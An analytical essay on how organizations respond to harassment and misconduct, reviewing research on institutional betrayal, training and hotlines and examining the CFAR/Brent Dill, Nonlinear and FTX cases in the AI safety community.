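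A single survey cannot show that the employers' responses caused these differences. For example, an employee who already disliked the job may remember the response as worse than it was. The research also comes largely from people who developed the idea, and Smidt worked at an organization named after institutional courage. Other studies have linked betrayal to worse health among students, hospital patients and members of the military, which makes the basic association more credible.

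*Institutional Silence and Informal Coping*, an interview study of nurses who had experienced violence at three hospitals in Riyadh, helps explain why silence can hurt. One nurse said that being ignored afterward "almost hurt more than the assault itself", and another thought reporting was pointless because nothing happened. The nurses who knew their hospital had a policy were the ones who described getting no response. A written policy can make things worse if it leads people to expect help they don't get.

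Harassment can also harm colleagues who aren't its target. *Sexual and Bystander Harassment Among Part-Time Employees* reviews evidence that witnessing or knowing about a coworker being harassed can lower morale, create fear and reinforce norms of silence. Nearly everyone may know how the last complaint turned out in an office of a dozen people.

### What a scandal does to trust

Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues (2020) found, in *The Moral Disillusionment Model of Organizational Transgressions*, that misconduct damaged trust in nonprofits more than trust in businesses, because people had expected better of nonprofits. In three experiments, 1,372 participants learned that an organization had committed fraud, exploited women or used unethical labor practices. The researchers told some participants that it was a nonprofit and others that it was a business. Nothing in the results suggested that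 a charity's good reputation protected it.

A nonprofit that loses more trust than a company does not necessarily end up less trusted, since it may have started higher. In the experiments on exploitation and labor practices, participants' intentions to buy from a nonprofit did not fall significantly more than their intentions to buy from a company. None of the experiments covered a company governed by a nonprofit, such as OpenAI. If higher expectations cause the extra loss of trust, companies that advertise a safety mission could suffer it too, but that remains a guess. *Nonprofit scandals* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several of the same researchers, reviews the wider literature on trust, donations, governance and apologies.

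People who give time may react differently to a scandal from people who give money. ERNOP (2026) summarizes a study of volunteers in which a scandal's moral intensity, roughly how serious they judged the wrong to be, affected their willingness to donate but had no significant effect on their willingness to volunteer. Volunteers have friends and habits at an organization that a distant donor lacks. If employees are similar, an AI safety organization could lose its funders' confidence while keeping most of its staff, so staff loyalty would be poor evidence that a problem was small.

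A scandal can also hurt organizations that were not involved. Aseem Prakash and Nives Dolšak, professors at the University of Washington, used Twitter to study approval of nonprofits before and after the scandals at Oxfam and Save the Children, another aid charity. Dunne (2020), in *Prof. Aseem Prakash on The Conversation site*, notes that some unrelated charities with similar missions also lose support after such news. Twitter users are not a representative sample of donors, and online approval is not the same as donations. Spillover might be stronger in AI safety because the field is small and many outsiders could not tell its organizations apart, but its main funders know these organizations well and can judge them individually.

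The best-known theory of how organizations regain trust comes from Nicole Gillespie, who also worked on the nonprofit experiments, and Graham Dietz. In 2009 they argued that after a serious failure an organization must restrain whatever caused it, for example by removing people or imposing new controls, and give positive evidence of competence, good intentions and integrity. They described four stages: an immediate response, a diagnosis of what went wrong, reforms based on that diagnosis, and an evaluation of whether the reforms worked. This is a theory rather than a measured effect, although Gillespie and Dietz later published a case study of one organization with a colleague.

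The theory helps separate reform from public relations. By its standards, Oxfam responded quickly in 2011 and diagnosed much of the problem, but shared too little of what it found with outsiders. The later review by outside assessors fits the evaluation stage, which organizations can easily skip once the news coverage stops. An organization can express regret early, but it cannot credibly promise that the problem is over until someone has found the cause.

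### Training, grievance procedures and hotlines

American companies adopted two remedies for harassment, training and grievance procedures, before anyone had good evidence that they worked. By 1997, 95 percent of companies had grievance procedures and 75 percent trained all their employees, according to a *Harvard Business Review* article that Kalev (2020) co-wrote. The Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that such measures could help protect companies in harassment lawsuits. In 1980, when these programs were almost unknown in the federal government, 42 percent of women in a survey of federal workers reported harassment in the previous two years. By 1987 three-quarters of federal workers had completed training, but the figure was still 42 percent, and in 1994 it was 44 percent. The surveys asked about six specific behaviors, so workers' better understanding of the word "harassment" probably does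 not explain the lack of progress.

Dobbin and Kalev provide the most detailed evidence on these programs. They followed 805 private employers from 1971 to 2002. Reliable counts of harassment did not exist, so they measured the share of managers who were women. They reasoned that women often quit after harassment, so an effective program should keep more of them. They compared workplaces before and after each program began, controlling for other personnel policies and for trends in the state and industry. The results depended on how many women were already managers.

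| Program | Average across all workplaces | Where women were under 6.7 percent of managers | Where women were over 37.5 percent of managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance procedure | Fewer Asian-American women | Fewer Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women | More Hispanic women; possibly fewer white women |
| Training for managers | More white, Black and Asian-American women | More white women (about 16 percent) | More Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women (about 14 to 16 percent) |
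| Training for all employees | Fewer white women | No significant gains | Fewer white women |

The percentages are relative, so a 16 percent rise would take a group from 5 percent of managers to 5.8 percent.

Dobbin and Kalev think that manager training works better because it treats trainees as allies who can spot trouble and step in. Training for all employees usually lists forbidden behavior and treats the audience as suspects. In laboratory studies, some men who scored high on propensity to harass scored even higher after that kind of training. Grievance procedures can lead to retaliation. In one survey of federal workers, 66 percent of those who complained said they faced it, and complaints seldom led an employer to move or dismiss the harasser. Training managers did not make the grievance procedures work any better.

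The study's main weakness is its indirect measure. Women become managers or leave for many reasons, and a company may introduce a grievance procedure because it already has a problem that is driving women out. Dobbin and Kalev did rule out the possibility that manager training works only by signaling support for equality, since diversity training for managers did not have the same effect. Their evidence supports choosing manager training over the usual lecture for all staff, but it does not show that an organization would be better off without any way to complain.

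Hotlines have a better record, at least for the companies that run them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms, using data from the largest provider of such systems. Employees can report anonymously through these systems and bypass their supervisors. American law requires public companies to have them for accounting concerns, but only 0.7 percent of reports were about accounting. Almost 55 percent concerned personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment. Firms with more reports later had fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were lower.

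Stubben and Welch gave effect sizes for an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared firms one standard deviation apart in their use of internal reporting systems, roughly the gap between an average firm and one that uses its system more than five in six firms do. The heavier user had 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 percent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 percent. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that heavier use led to more reports to regulators. But firms with weak corporate governance also used their systems less, so good management might explain both the heavier use and the fewer lawsuits.

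This study and Dobbin and Kalev's examined different complaint systems and measured different outcomes, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. A formal grievance usually sets a named employee against a colleague, while a hotline lets someone pass on information without starting a dispute. Neither study measured harassment directly. Lawsuits might fall because managers stopped the misconduct or because they paid complainants to leave quietly, so a hotline could help a company more than it helps the people who call it.

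Many workers want someone independent to complain to. In 2019 and 2020, Corbett and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had experienced harassment at work, most of them in service jobs around San Francisco. Thirteen had told nobody at work. Interviewees valued leaders who made it clear in advance that harassment was unacceptable, a person outside the normal chain of command to report to, words of support, and action afterward. The interviews show what makes people feel safer, but they don't measure how much harassment each practice prevents. Dobbin and Kalev relay a recommendation for ombudspersons, independent staff who hear complaints confidentially and explain the options. They also mention online systems that hold a complaint until someone else reports the same person. They don't give a measured effect for either.

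There is even less evidence for other common remedies. Organizations routinely respond to a scandal with a new code of conduct, an investigation by a law firm, a short public summary and an apology. None of the studies here measured whether these steps reduce later misconduct. An investigation can still be worth having because it can establish facts and lead to a dismissal, and an outside audit can find cases that an organization failed to report, as one did at Oxfam. But an organization that has taken all four steps would still need other evidence to show that it had become safer.

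### Why more complaints can be good news

The number of reports an organization receives equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a charity has 40 incidents of harassment in a year and people report 10 percent of them, so it receives four reports. It then trains its managers and hires an ombudsperson whom staff trust. The next year there are 20 incidents and people report half of them, so the charity receives ten reports. The number of reports has more than doubled even though harassment has halved.

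Reports can also fall while incidents rise. If the charity had punished someone for complaining, incidents might have risen to 50 while the reporting rate fell to 4 percent. The charity would then have received two reports, and its managers could have told donors that complaints were down by half.

A rising number of reports does not prove that things are improving, because incidents may have increased too. To tell whether they have, an organization needs to estimate the reporting rate, which it can do with an anonymous survey that asks everyone whether they experienced specific behaviors and whether they reported them. The questions should describe the behaviors because people often do not call what happened to them harassment. Without such an estimate, the roughly 20 complaints a year that CEA's Community Health team receives cannot show how common misconduct is in effective altruism. The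 formula is also only approximate, since several people may report one incident and some reports are mistaken.

### Organizations of ten to fifty people

Most AI safety nonprofits are much smaller than the employers in the best studies. Dobbin and Kalev's workforce data covered workplaces with more than 100 workers, or 50 for federal contractors, and Stubben and Welch studied listed companies. Smidt and colleagues come closest, since 72 of the 317 people in their analysis worked for employers with 10 to 49 staff and another 35 for smaller ones. But their main results combine employers of all sizes, so they do not show whether a bad response hurts more in a small organization.

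Manager training probably carries over best to small nonprofits. A nonprofit with four managers can teach all of them to recognize harassment and step in. The estimated gain of 14 to 16 percent does not carry over, because one manager's departure would change the figures of a nonprofit that small by far more. Training also does little good if the founder is the person accused and the other managers all answer to the founder.

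Hotlines are harder to adapt to small organizations. Anonymity protects someone in a company of 10,000, but in a group of 15 the details of a complaint usually identify the person who made it. The number of reports is also nearly useless as a measure of misconduct in a small group, where a year without reports is weak evidence that nothing happened. If an organization has two incidents a year, each with a one-in-four chance of leading to a report, there is a 56 percent chance that it receives no reports (again with illustrative numbers).

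The research on aid charities applies only partly to AI safety organizations. Their staff rarely control food or shelter for desperate people, so the exploitation in Haiti has no close parallel in their work. But they do control jobs, grants and introductions. Overconfidence in admired colleagues also seems at least as likely among people who share a social circle. The findings on public reactions are less informative, because Hornsey and colleagues studied consumers. A small research group may depend instead on two or three grantmakers, who can ask for an investigator's full report before deciding whether to renew a grant.

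Small organizations could share an outside complaints office. This would restore some anonymity, and the office could notice when people at different employers complained about the same person, which no single employer would see. It would need to be independent enough from funders and leaders that people would use it. It would also need some power to act on what it learned, because if it only listened, people who complained would have the same experience as the nurses in Riyadh.

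## Complaints judged by peers at CFAR and Nonlinear

Few AI safety organizations have an outside office that hears complaints, so colleagues, friends and forum readers have often investigated them. Two such cases left a detailed public record. In 2018 a panel of volunteers at the Center for Applied Rationality privately judged a complaint against another volunteer. In 2023 Ben Pace, who had managed a shared office, investigated a nonprofit called Nonlinear on his own initiative and published his conclusions.

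### CFAR's volunteer panel

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, sometimes to people who work on AI risk. It belongs to the rationalist community, a social network that formed around the forum LessWrong and overlaps with effective altruism and AI safety. In 2017 CFAR appointed three volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee, to hear disputes among its alumni and recommend what to do.

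In January 2018 a former partner of Brent Dill accused him of abuse in a complaint to the panel. Dill had attended two CFAR workshops and worked as a volunteer or contractor at three other programs. He did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment in 2023. In *Brent Dill*, Defender (2026), a supporter who works with him, insists that he did nothing wrong, but concedes two lines later that he obviously did something wrong. Defender also claims that everyone close to the matter accepts Dill's version of events, but never says what that version is.

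In April the panel advised CFAR not to ban Dill, and CFAR's leaders agreed. According to CFAR's March 2019 account, the panel had left the allegations out of its report to protect privacy, so the leaders did not know that anyone had alleged abuse. CFAR conceded that they should have been suspicious anyway, because the report repeated Dill's stories about himself almost word for word. Bloomberg quoted the panel's summary as calling him "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy", a judgment about his usefulness to CFAR, which the complainant had not asked about.

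The allegations became public in September 2018, in three online posts. Bloomberg reported that two former partners, both 19 during the relationships and about half Dill's age, accused him of using drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme sadomasochistic scenes. CFAR, which knew Dill, said it had come to believe that he had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners. No court has made such a finding. Defender calls the public picture of Dill a made-up story.

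The panel then emailed people in the community about its investigation and named the accuser, who had spoken in confidence. It also claimed that the posts contained nothing new. CFAR said in its first apology that this was false, and later explained that the panel had known most of what was in one post but not what was in the other two. CFAR disbanded the panel, provisionally banned Dill and took the blame for any lack of resources and oversight. It described the ban as a precaution that would suit any allegation of this kind, proven or not. Naming the accuser is a clear example of institutional betrayal, because the people CFAR had appointed to help caused the harm.

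The March account added an incident at a 2017 summer program for high school students, where Dill was on staff. CFAR said he had invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff intervened, but the student had already decided not to go. CFAR did not believe that any student came to harm, and the student agreed. Defender's general defense of Dill does not address the camp. CFAR kept Dill out of later youth programs but let him attend other events, a decision it now calls a mistake. The employee Dill had persuaded parted ways with CFAR in November 2018, partly over the incident.

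CFAR blamed itself for spending a lot of time on its curriculum and very little on vetting volunteers and guests. It also blamed itself for relying on its staff's judgment of people, even though some staff were friends with Dill and several later felt that he had manipulated them. The panel had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners, though doing so might have revealed a pattern. CFAR admitted that it had not made sure the panel researched how to investigate abuse. In de Bruin Cardoso's terms, this looks more like moral naivety than moral justification, since nobody seems to have thought that the mission justified abuse.

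CFAR's September apology left out Dill's work at CFAR programs, his friendships with staff and the incident at the camp, all of which CFAR must have known about by then. The March account is unusually candid, and CFAR published it even though some people who saw a draft warned that its length would make CFAR look largely responsible for what Dill had done. Critics concluded that CFAR was revealing as little as it could until they pressed it for more. The account's lead author replied that two people had spent at least dozens of hours searching it for bias and had shown drafts to friends likely to object. That is a good defense of the account's quality, but it doesn't explain the six-month wait.

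CFAR also said it had changed its policies to make it easier for staff to veto invitations and raise concerns. One critic wanted outsiders to check whether the reforms worked, as assessors had done at Oxfam, but no one has done so yet.

### First-person accounts and Bloomberg's report

In 2021, two people who had worked in the same community published accounts of their experiences without going through any panel. Zoe Curzi described psychological harm from her time at Leverage Research, a nonprofit that studied psychology, and its founder, Geoff Anders, responded with a sympathetic public letter. Jessica Taylor then wrote about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, where her job had sometimes involved imagining the worst suffering AI could inflict. She had a psychotic breakdown in 2017 and attributed it partly to this work and to the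 people around her, though she acknowledged having taken psychedelics.

Replies to the two accounts mostly concerned whether MIRI and CFAR resembled Leverage. One person familiar with CFAR's teaching said that a technique it used had little in common with Leverage's psychological methods. Another, who had helped run CFAR's training, guessed that the harm per person among its early staff was about a tenth of that in the worst-affected part of Leverage. This person had a stake in the answer and no survey to support the estimate. Commenters shared many more memories in the forum discussions, but no one was responsible for deciding which were accurate.

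In March 2023, Bloomberg reported that eight women said sexual harassment and abuse were common among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Five alleged that men in this community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Bloomberg did not name the men in most of these accounts, so readers could not hear their side.

Two accounts bear on whether belief in a vital mission keeps people quiet. One woman said that after she accused a prominent AI researcher of sexual abuse, others told her that her allegations were harming progress on AI safety. Rochelle Shen, who had run a group house, said that a woman mediating a sexual misconduct allegation kept reminding her of the possible consequences for the man's career and for the community. If these accounts are accurate, some people weighed complaints against the cause, which the CFAR case alone does not show.

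Readers in effective altruism objected that several of the incidents were years old, that they concerned rationalists more than EA, and that the article gave little detail about how the community had dealt with them. Others answered that journalists find only people willing to talk, so the true number was probably higher. Both points are sound, so the article is poor evidence of how common abuse was in 2023. It is better evidence that some women felt their peers had punished them for complaining.

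### Pace's inquiry into Nonlinear

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear in 2021. According to *Practically-A-Book Review*, a later review of the dispute, Nonlinear ran many small projects, such as a podcast of forum posts about AI safety and effective altruism, prizes for writing, and quick grants to charities that lost their funding when FTX collapsed. Woods, Spartz and his brother Drew lived together and moved between rented homes once or twice a month. Two employees, whom Pace gave the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe, joined them for part of 2022.

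The inquiry began by accident. In March 2023, Pace let Woods and Drew Spartz visit the shared office he managed, despite a strongly negative reference, because he thought vague anonymous reports should not be enough to exclude anyone. On the first day of the visit, another person in the office told him that two former employees had had terrible experiences at Nonlinear and were afraid to speak. Pace wanted to post a one-paragraph warning for the office's users, but the person who had told him feared reprisals against the former employees and asked him not to.

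Pace then decided that no one would take the claims seriously until he investigated. He spent more than 30 hours on calls with 10 to 15 people who had dealt with Nonlinear, read texts and financial records, and interviewed Alice and Chloe at length. He later estimated in *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (Pace, 2023) that the work took about 320 hours over six months. He put a long list of concerns to the founders, in a call of about three hours, only after he had finished a draft and gotten the two women's permission to publish.

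He published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023) that September. Alice and Chloe alleged that they had depended on the founders for money, housing and companionship, and that the founders had refused their requests to live separately. Chloe said Nonlinear had offered her a package worth about $75,000 a year but paid her only $1,000 a month in cash, with the rest in rent, food and travel. Alice said she had received no pay for her first five months and about $8,000 in all. The founders told Pace that they had wanted close companions as well as employees and had often brought in visitors to prevent loneliness. They admitted the arrangement had gone poorly and said they would not repeat it.

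The most serious charge was retaliation. Both women said they feared the founders would damage their careers if they talked. Pace reported that Woods had sent Alice messages he read as a veiled threat, and that Emerson Spartz had boasted to several people about crushing his enemies, including by hiring someone to stalk them. Spartz denied saying he would do this and thought he had probably been describing what an opponent might do. He said he told harsh business stories to toughen up naive people. Woods said that Alice had been spreading falsehoods about her for months and that warning her was fairer than going public without warning.

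The founders also said that when Alice left, they had offered her rooms with friends if she promised not to tell those friends lies about them. Pace thought Woods had offered basic necessities to someone in need on condition that she say nothing bad. The two accounts differ mainly over who would decide what counted as a lie. In practice, the founders would probably have decided, so the promise would have worked much like a non-disparagement clause.

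Pace warned at the top of his post that he had searched for negative information and had not tried to give a balanced picture. He was 85 percent confident that both women had good reason to fear retaliation, far more than at any other organization in the field. Becker (2023), who had also heard from both women, wrote that Pace had relayed their account faithfully, and added that he had never heard any claim of improper conduct by Drew Spartz. Becker's comment supports Pace's accuracy as a reporter, but it does not establish that the women's account was correct.

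Near the end of the post, Pace announced that he would pay each woman $5,000 of his own money for her courage, time and permission to publish. The payment could have biased their testimony if they expected it during the interviews, but hardly at all if they learned of it afterward. One reader said Pace should have mentioned the payment at the beginning, where he listed other reasons for caution.

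### The request for more time

Nonlinear asked Pace to wait another week so it could collect evidence. When he would not, it wrote that "we intend to pursue legal action for libel against Ben Pace personally" and against his employer, Lightcone, if he published the draft unchanged. He published anyway. By one critic's count, Nonlinear had about 60 hours to respond to six months of work. Nonlinear says it told Pace it had screenshots and other proof that some claims were false, and that he refused to look at them. A colleague of Pace's answered that Pace had spoken to the founders more than once and that the fear of retaliation justified not working with them more closely.

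An accused employer who knows that a damaging article is coming can pressure sources, so fear of retaliation is a reason to keep the notice short. It is a weaker reason for declining to look at documents. Alice and Chloe had already agreed to publication, and reading a contract or text messages would not have exposed them further. Pace had spent half a year on the story, and with a few more days he might have corrected claims that later damaged his credibility.

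The threat to sue also hurt Nonlinear. Many readers took it as confirmation of what the two women had said about intimidation. Some argued that rich people routinely use such threats to silence critics who would win in court but can't afford the case, though neither side in this dispute could be sure that the other had less money. Nonlinear's defenders replied that Pace's six months of collecting damaging material was just as threatening as a lawsuit, and that a person facing false accusations may reasonably turn to the courts.

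### The rebuttal and what survived it

Within days of publication, Nonlinear said it disputed 85 claims, but at first it answered only one in detail, about food. It published its full reply in December 2023, with an appendix of about 200 pages containing texts, contracts and other records. In the table, "supported" means the two sides agree on the core fact, though they may disagree about what it meant.

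| Claim in Pace's post or by a former employee | Reply from Nonlinear | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cash pay was $1,000 a month plus living costs | True, but the package was worth about $70,000 a year | Supported; value contested |
| Chloe drove for work without a license for one to two months | True, but the usual fine is small and she was excited to learn | Supported |
| Woods warned Alice that her career was at risk | Woods said that telling her own side would end Alice's career, in answer to falsehoods | Warning supported; whether it was retaliation contested |
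| Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border | It was legal medicine from a pharmacy | Request supported; illegality contested |
| Chloe's pay terms were never put in writing | A written contract and recorded interviews exist | Contested |
| Alice was nearly out of money and afraid to quit | She said she had a business earning about $3,000 a month, and she controlled a large project budget | Contested |
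| The employees could not live apart from the founders | Alice lived elsewhere for two of four months | Contested |
| The founders discouraged contact with partners and family | Chloe's boyfriend lived with them for two of five months, and Alice spent a month with her family | Contested |
| Nobody would get vegan food for Alice when she was ill | The founders bought some and offered to cook more | Contested |
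| Nonlinear did not pay Alice what it owed | Bank records show that it did | Withdrawn |

The first complaint Pace heard included the last claim. He wrote in his post that he no longer thought the claim entirely accurate and that Alice did not make it. Nonlinear says both women had made the accusation many times before and should have admitted it was false. Pace also recorded a correction from Woods that the package discussed with Chloe was worth $70,000 a year, not $75,000.

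Nonlinear's evidence is strongest on matters of record, such as where people lived and what they were paid. Even a reader who trusted Pace and Alice thought an outsider could reasonably consider the accusation about food false, though Alice still disputes part of Nonlinear's account. Nonlinear's answer about the drugs is less convincing. Before publication, Pace sent Emerson Spartz a summary of the founders' position, which Spartz called a good summary. It described a request for both "productivity-related and recreational drugs", which is hard to reconcile with a request for legal medicine alone. It also said the founders dropped the request when they learned that a prescription was necessary.

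Nonlinear stressed that only two of its 21 employees had complained. Pace had put the total at about seven, including unpaid interns. Either way, Alice and Chloe were apparently the only employees who lived with the founders, so the satisfaction of remote workers is weak evidence about their situation. This case is the best evidence so far that shared housing makes it harder to complain. An employee who quarrelled with the founders risked losing her job, her home and most of her social contact.

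The undisputed facts were enough to justify a warning to job applicants. Nonlinear mixed pay with room and board and let an employee run errands without a driver's license, and one of its founders told a former employee that a public dispute would end her career. The contested claims about isolation and hunger made the story more shocking and most needed checking against documents. In his closing notes, Pace admitted to "a lot of genuine uncertainty about who did what." He hoped the founders could show they were less to blame than it seemed, but still thought that intimidating people who had been hurt was unacceptable.

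Nonlinear also published private information about the two women's pasts. It argued that readers needed this to judge whether to believe them, and that Pace's refusal to look at its evidence had left it no choice. Whether or not the information was relevant, its publication showed anyone thinking of complaining about another employer that the same might happen to them. LessWrong's moderators suspended a user for a week for trying to reveal the women's real names. Some readers asked why the founders, whom Pace had named from the start, deserved less protection than their accusers.

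### How peers compare with outside investigators

Organizations can instead hire professional investigators. WIRED reported that a co-founder of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that works on holding technology companies accountable, resigned during an outside workplace investigation. The resignation is neither an admission nor a finding, since people leave for many reasons during an inquiry. An employer that hires investigators can tell its staff to cooperate and hand over its own records. Pace had no such power over Nonlinear, and CFAR's panel had none over a volunteer's private life. But the employer usually decides what to publish, as Oxfam did with its report on Halima Begum.

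Neither peer inquiry was fast, although speed ought to be an advantage of the method. CFAR's panel took about three months to reach a decision that CFAR reversed within days of the public posts. Pace took six months. Oxfam's investigators in 2011 finished within weeks, because the charity paid them and could send them to Haiti. Volunteers have to fit the work around their jobs. But peers can be quicker to start, and Pace began asking questions on the day he heard the complaint.

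Knowing the community helps an investigator. People told Pace things they might never have told a law firm, and some said they were relieved to have finally found someone to tell. At CFAR, the same closeness did harm. Staff had often noticed behavior by Dill that they thought was manipulative, and had kept him out of some events, but they never put these observations together, and some of them liked him. An outsider would have known less about him at first but would have had less reason to believe his stories.

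Publicity helped people who had complained in vain, since CFAR acted against Dill only after the posts appeared. It also let readers test both sides' claims about Nonlinear, which they could not have done with a confidential report. But in a public argument, whoever published most recently has the advantage. One reader said everything had seemed obvious after Pace's post, and again after Nonlinear's reply. Most people who read an accusation in September will not read 200 pages of evidence in December, so an early mistake is hard to correct.

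The biggest weakness in both cases was the investigators' lack of neutrality. CFAR's panel favored the accused by adopting Dill's view of himself, while Pace searched for negative information about Nonlinear's founders. Neither had a procedure to correct for this. A good procedure would give the accused a fixed period to reply, require the investigator to look at any documents the accused offers, and share complainants' names only with people who need them. An organization can adopt these rules without hiring a law firm, but they work only if it sets them before it knows who the accused is.

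Concern about funding also discouraged people from speaking up. Four people helped Pace only on condition that he not share their information with CEA's Community Health team. A manager of that team later conceded that its role was not always clear. Some of the four expected that speaking up would hurt their chances of funding. This is more direct evidence than anything from the Oxfam case that having only a few funders can discourage complaints, although it comes from Pace's summary of confidential interviews.

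Pace did not want to run another investigation. He warned readers not to assume that anyone was now watching for misconduct, and estimated that Lightcone would need about $800,000 a year to make it worthwhile to keep someone on such work full time. Funders could do part of the job for much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Nonlinear $599,000 in the first half of 2022, while Alice and Chloe were working there. A funder in that position can ask for employment contracts and payroll records before it makes a grant.

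## FTX money in AI safety and the hiring of Caroline Ellison

Charities rarely check where a donor's money comes from. In 2022 several AI safety organizations took money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was defrauding its customers. In 2026 Manifund, a funding platform that began with one of FTX's grants, hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to her part in the fraud.

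### How FTX came to fund AI safety

FTX's donations originated in effective altruism. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded CEA, met Bankman-Fried in 2013 and persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give his money away, which effective altruists call earning to give. TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, describes what followed. In 2017 Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, founded the crypto trading firm Alameda Research and planned to donate half its profits. Two EA donors financed it at the start: Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent it cryptocurrency worth $110 million. Bankman-Fried started FTX in the spring of 2019 while still running Alameda.

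In 2022 FTX set up the Future Fund to make grants to EA causes. Nick Beckstead ran it while he was a trustee of Effective Ventures (EV), and MacAskill, another EV trustee, advised it. TIME reports that the fund gave away more than $160 million in under nine months. About $33 million went to organizations connected to MacAskill, including $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy. Only part of the fund's grants went to AI work, because it also supported other causes, such as preventing pandemics. FTX's largest payment to an AI safety organization was its investment of about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold the stake for more than twice as much.

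The Future Fund distributed some of its money through regranting, in which a donor gives several people, called regrantors, a budget each to spend on grants that fit the donor's aims. Regrantors can find projects that a funder's own staff would never hear about. Manifund, which later launched a regranting program of about $2 million, credits the Future Fund with pioneering the model. Regranting spreads decisions among many people but does not diversify the source of the money, and every regrantor at the Future Fund depended on FTX.

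### The fraud

FTX collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of its customers' money gone. Prosecutors said that since 2019 Bankman-Fried had spent customers' money on investments, charity, Alameda's trades and political donations in other people's names. In 2023 a jury convicted him on seven counts, including wire fraud and money laundering, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. According to Newser's *Caroline Ellison Leaves US Custody After 14 Months*, he was still appealing in January 2026.

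Ellison had been Alameda's chief executive and had once dated Bankman-Fried. She pleaded guilty and testified extensively against him (ABC News, *Caroline Ellison begins 2-year sentence for her role in Bankman-Fried's FTX fraud*). Judge Lewis Kaplan called her cooperation "very, very substantial" and sentenced her to two years in prison (Neumeister, 2024, *Caroline Ellison gets two years in prison over role in FTX fraud*). These outcomes establish that Bankman-Fried and Ellison committed crimes, but not whether the people who took FTX's money should have been more suspicious.

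### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

Alameda almost broke up within months of its founding. In April 2018, four executives confronted Bankman-Fried, offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he stayed. In a planning document for the meeting, which TIME reviewed, they accused him of gross negligence, of "misreporting numbers" and of failing to tell investors about poor performance. They wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused to leave, and all four resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. Naia Bouscal, an Alameda software engineer, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and that Bankman-Fried treated its own capital and its trading capital as one pool. Three former employees said he had inappropriate romantic relationships with subordinates. Bankman-Fried declined through a lawyer to answer TIME's questions.

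Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, according to four people who knew of the discussions. They questioned Bankman-Fried's honesty and business ethics, his relationships with subordinates, and his taking sole control of Alameda after promising otherwise. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. TIME's sources said the concerns were met with excuses, such as that startups often have squabbles. Just after the collapse, MacAskill wrote that if Bankman-Fried had lied and misused customers' funds, "he betrayed me". MacAskill and Beckstead later declined to answer detailed questions, citing an investigation that EV had commissioned, and Karnofsky did not respond.

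Bouscal made the most serious allegation about how a leader responded, saying that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. Bouscal was with Mac Aulay at the time and spoke to her right afterward, but they are close friends, and TIME gave no details of the threat. MacAskill refused to answer TIME's questions, including those about this call. In *Time article discussion*, a thread on the EA Forum, one reader said it was impossible to tell how far "basically threatened" was from "threatened", but thought MacAskill had made a major error in backing Bankman-Fried. Readers also debated Bouscal's statement that every other longtime effective altruist at Alameda had left over the same concerns. One considered it significant corroboration, and another pointed out that Caroline Ellison was an obvious exception.

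Bankman-Fried sat on the board of CEA's American arm, and by the end of 2018 CEA's leaders were debating by email whether he should stay. One wrote that MacAskill had dismissed worries about him as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019. One person also told TIME that CEA had held an internal investigation relating to Alameda that year, and that MacAskill, a friend of Bankman-Fried, had conducted part of it. CEA did not respond to TIME's questions about Bankman-Fried's departure, and MacAskill declined to discuss it. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* supports the outline of this account and quotes Mac Aulay, who said publicly that she had resigned "in part due to concerns over risk management and business ethics." CEA's spokesman declined to comment to Semafor.

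The warnings did not describe the crime that brought FTX down. Most came before FTX existed, so they could not have concerned its customers' deposits. None of the people who gave them said they had reported specific illegal acts, and none foresaw a fraud of that size. But besides complaints about an unpleasant manager, the warnings described poor records, mixed pools of money and misreported results, which are all warning signs of financial dishonesty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later alleged that there was no meaningful distinction between FTX customers' money and Alameda's own. It is unclear how much of the detail in these warnings reached the three leaders, but what TIME says they heard was reason enough to ask for audited accounts and to be careful about recommending him.

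In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" These messages are some of TIME's strongest evidence because they came out in a lawsuit and do not depend on anyone's memory.

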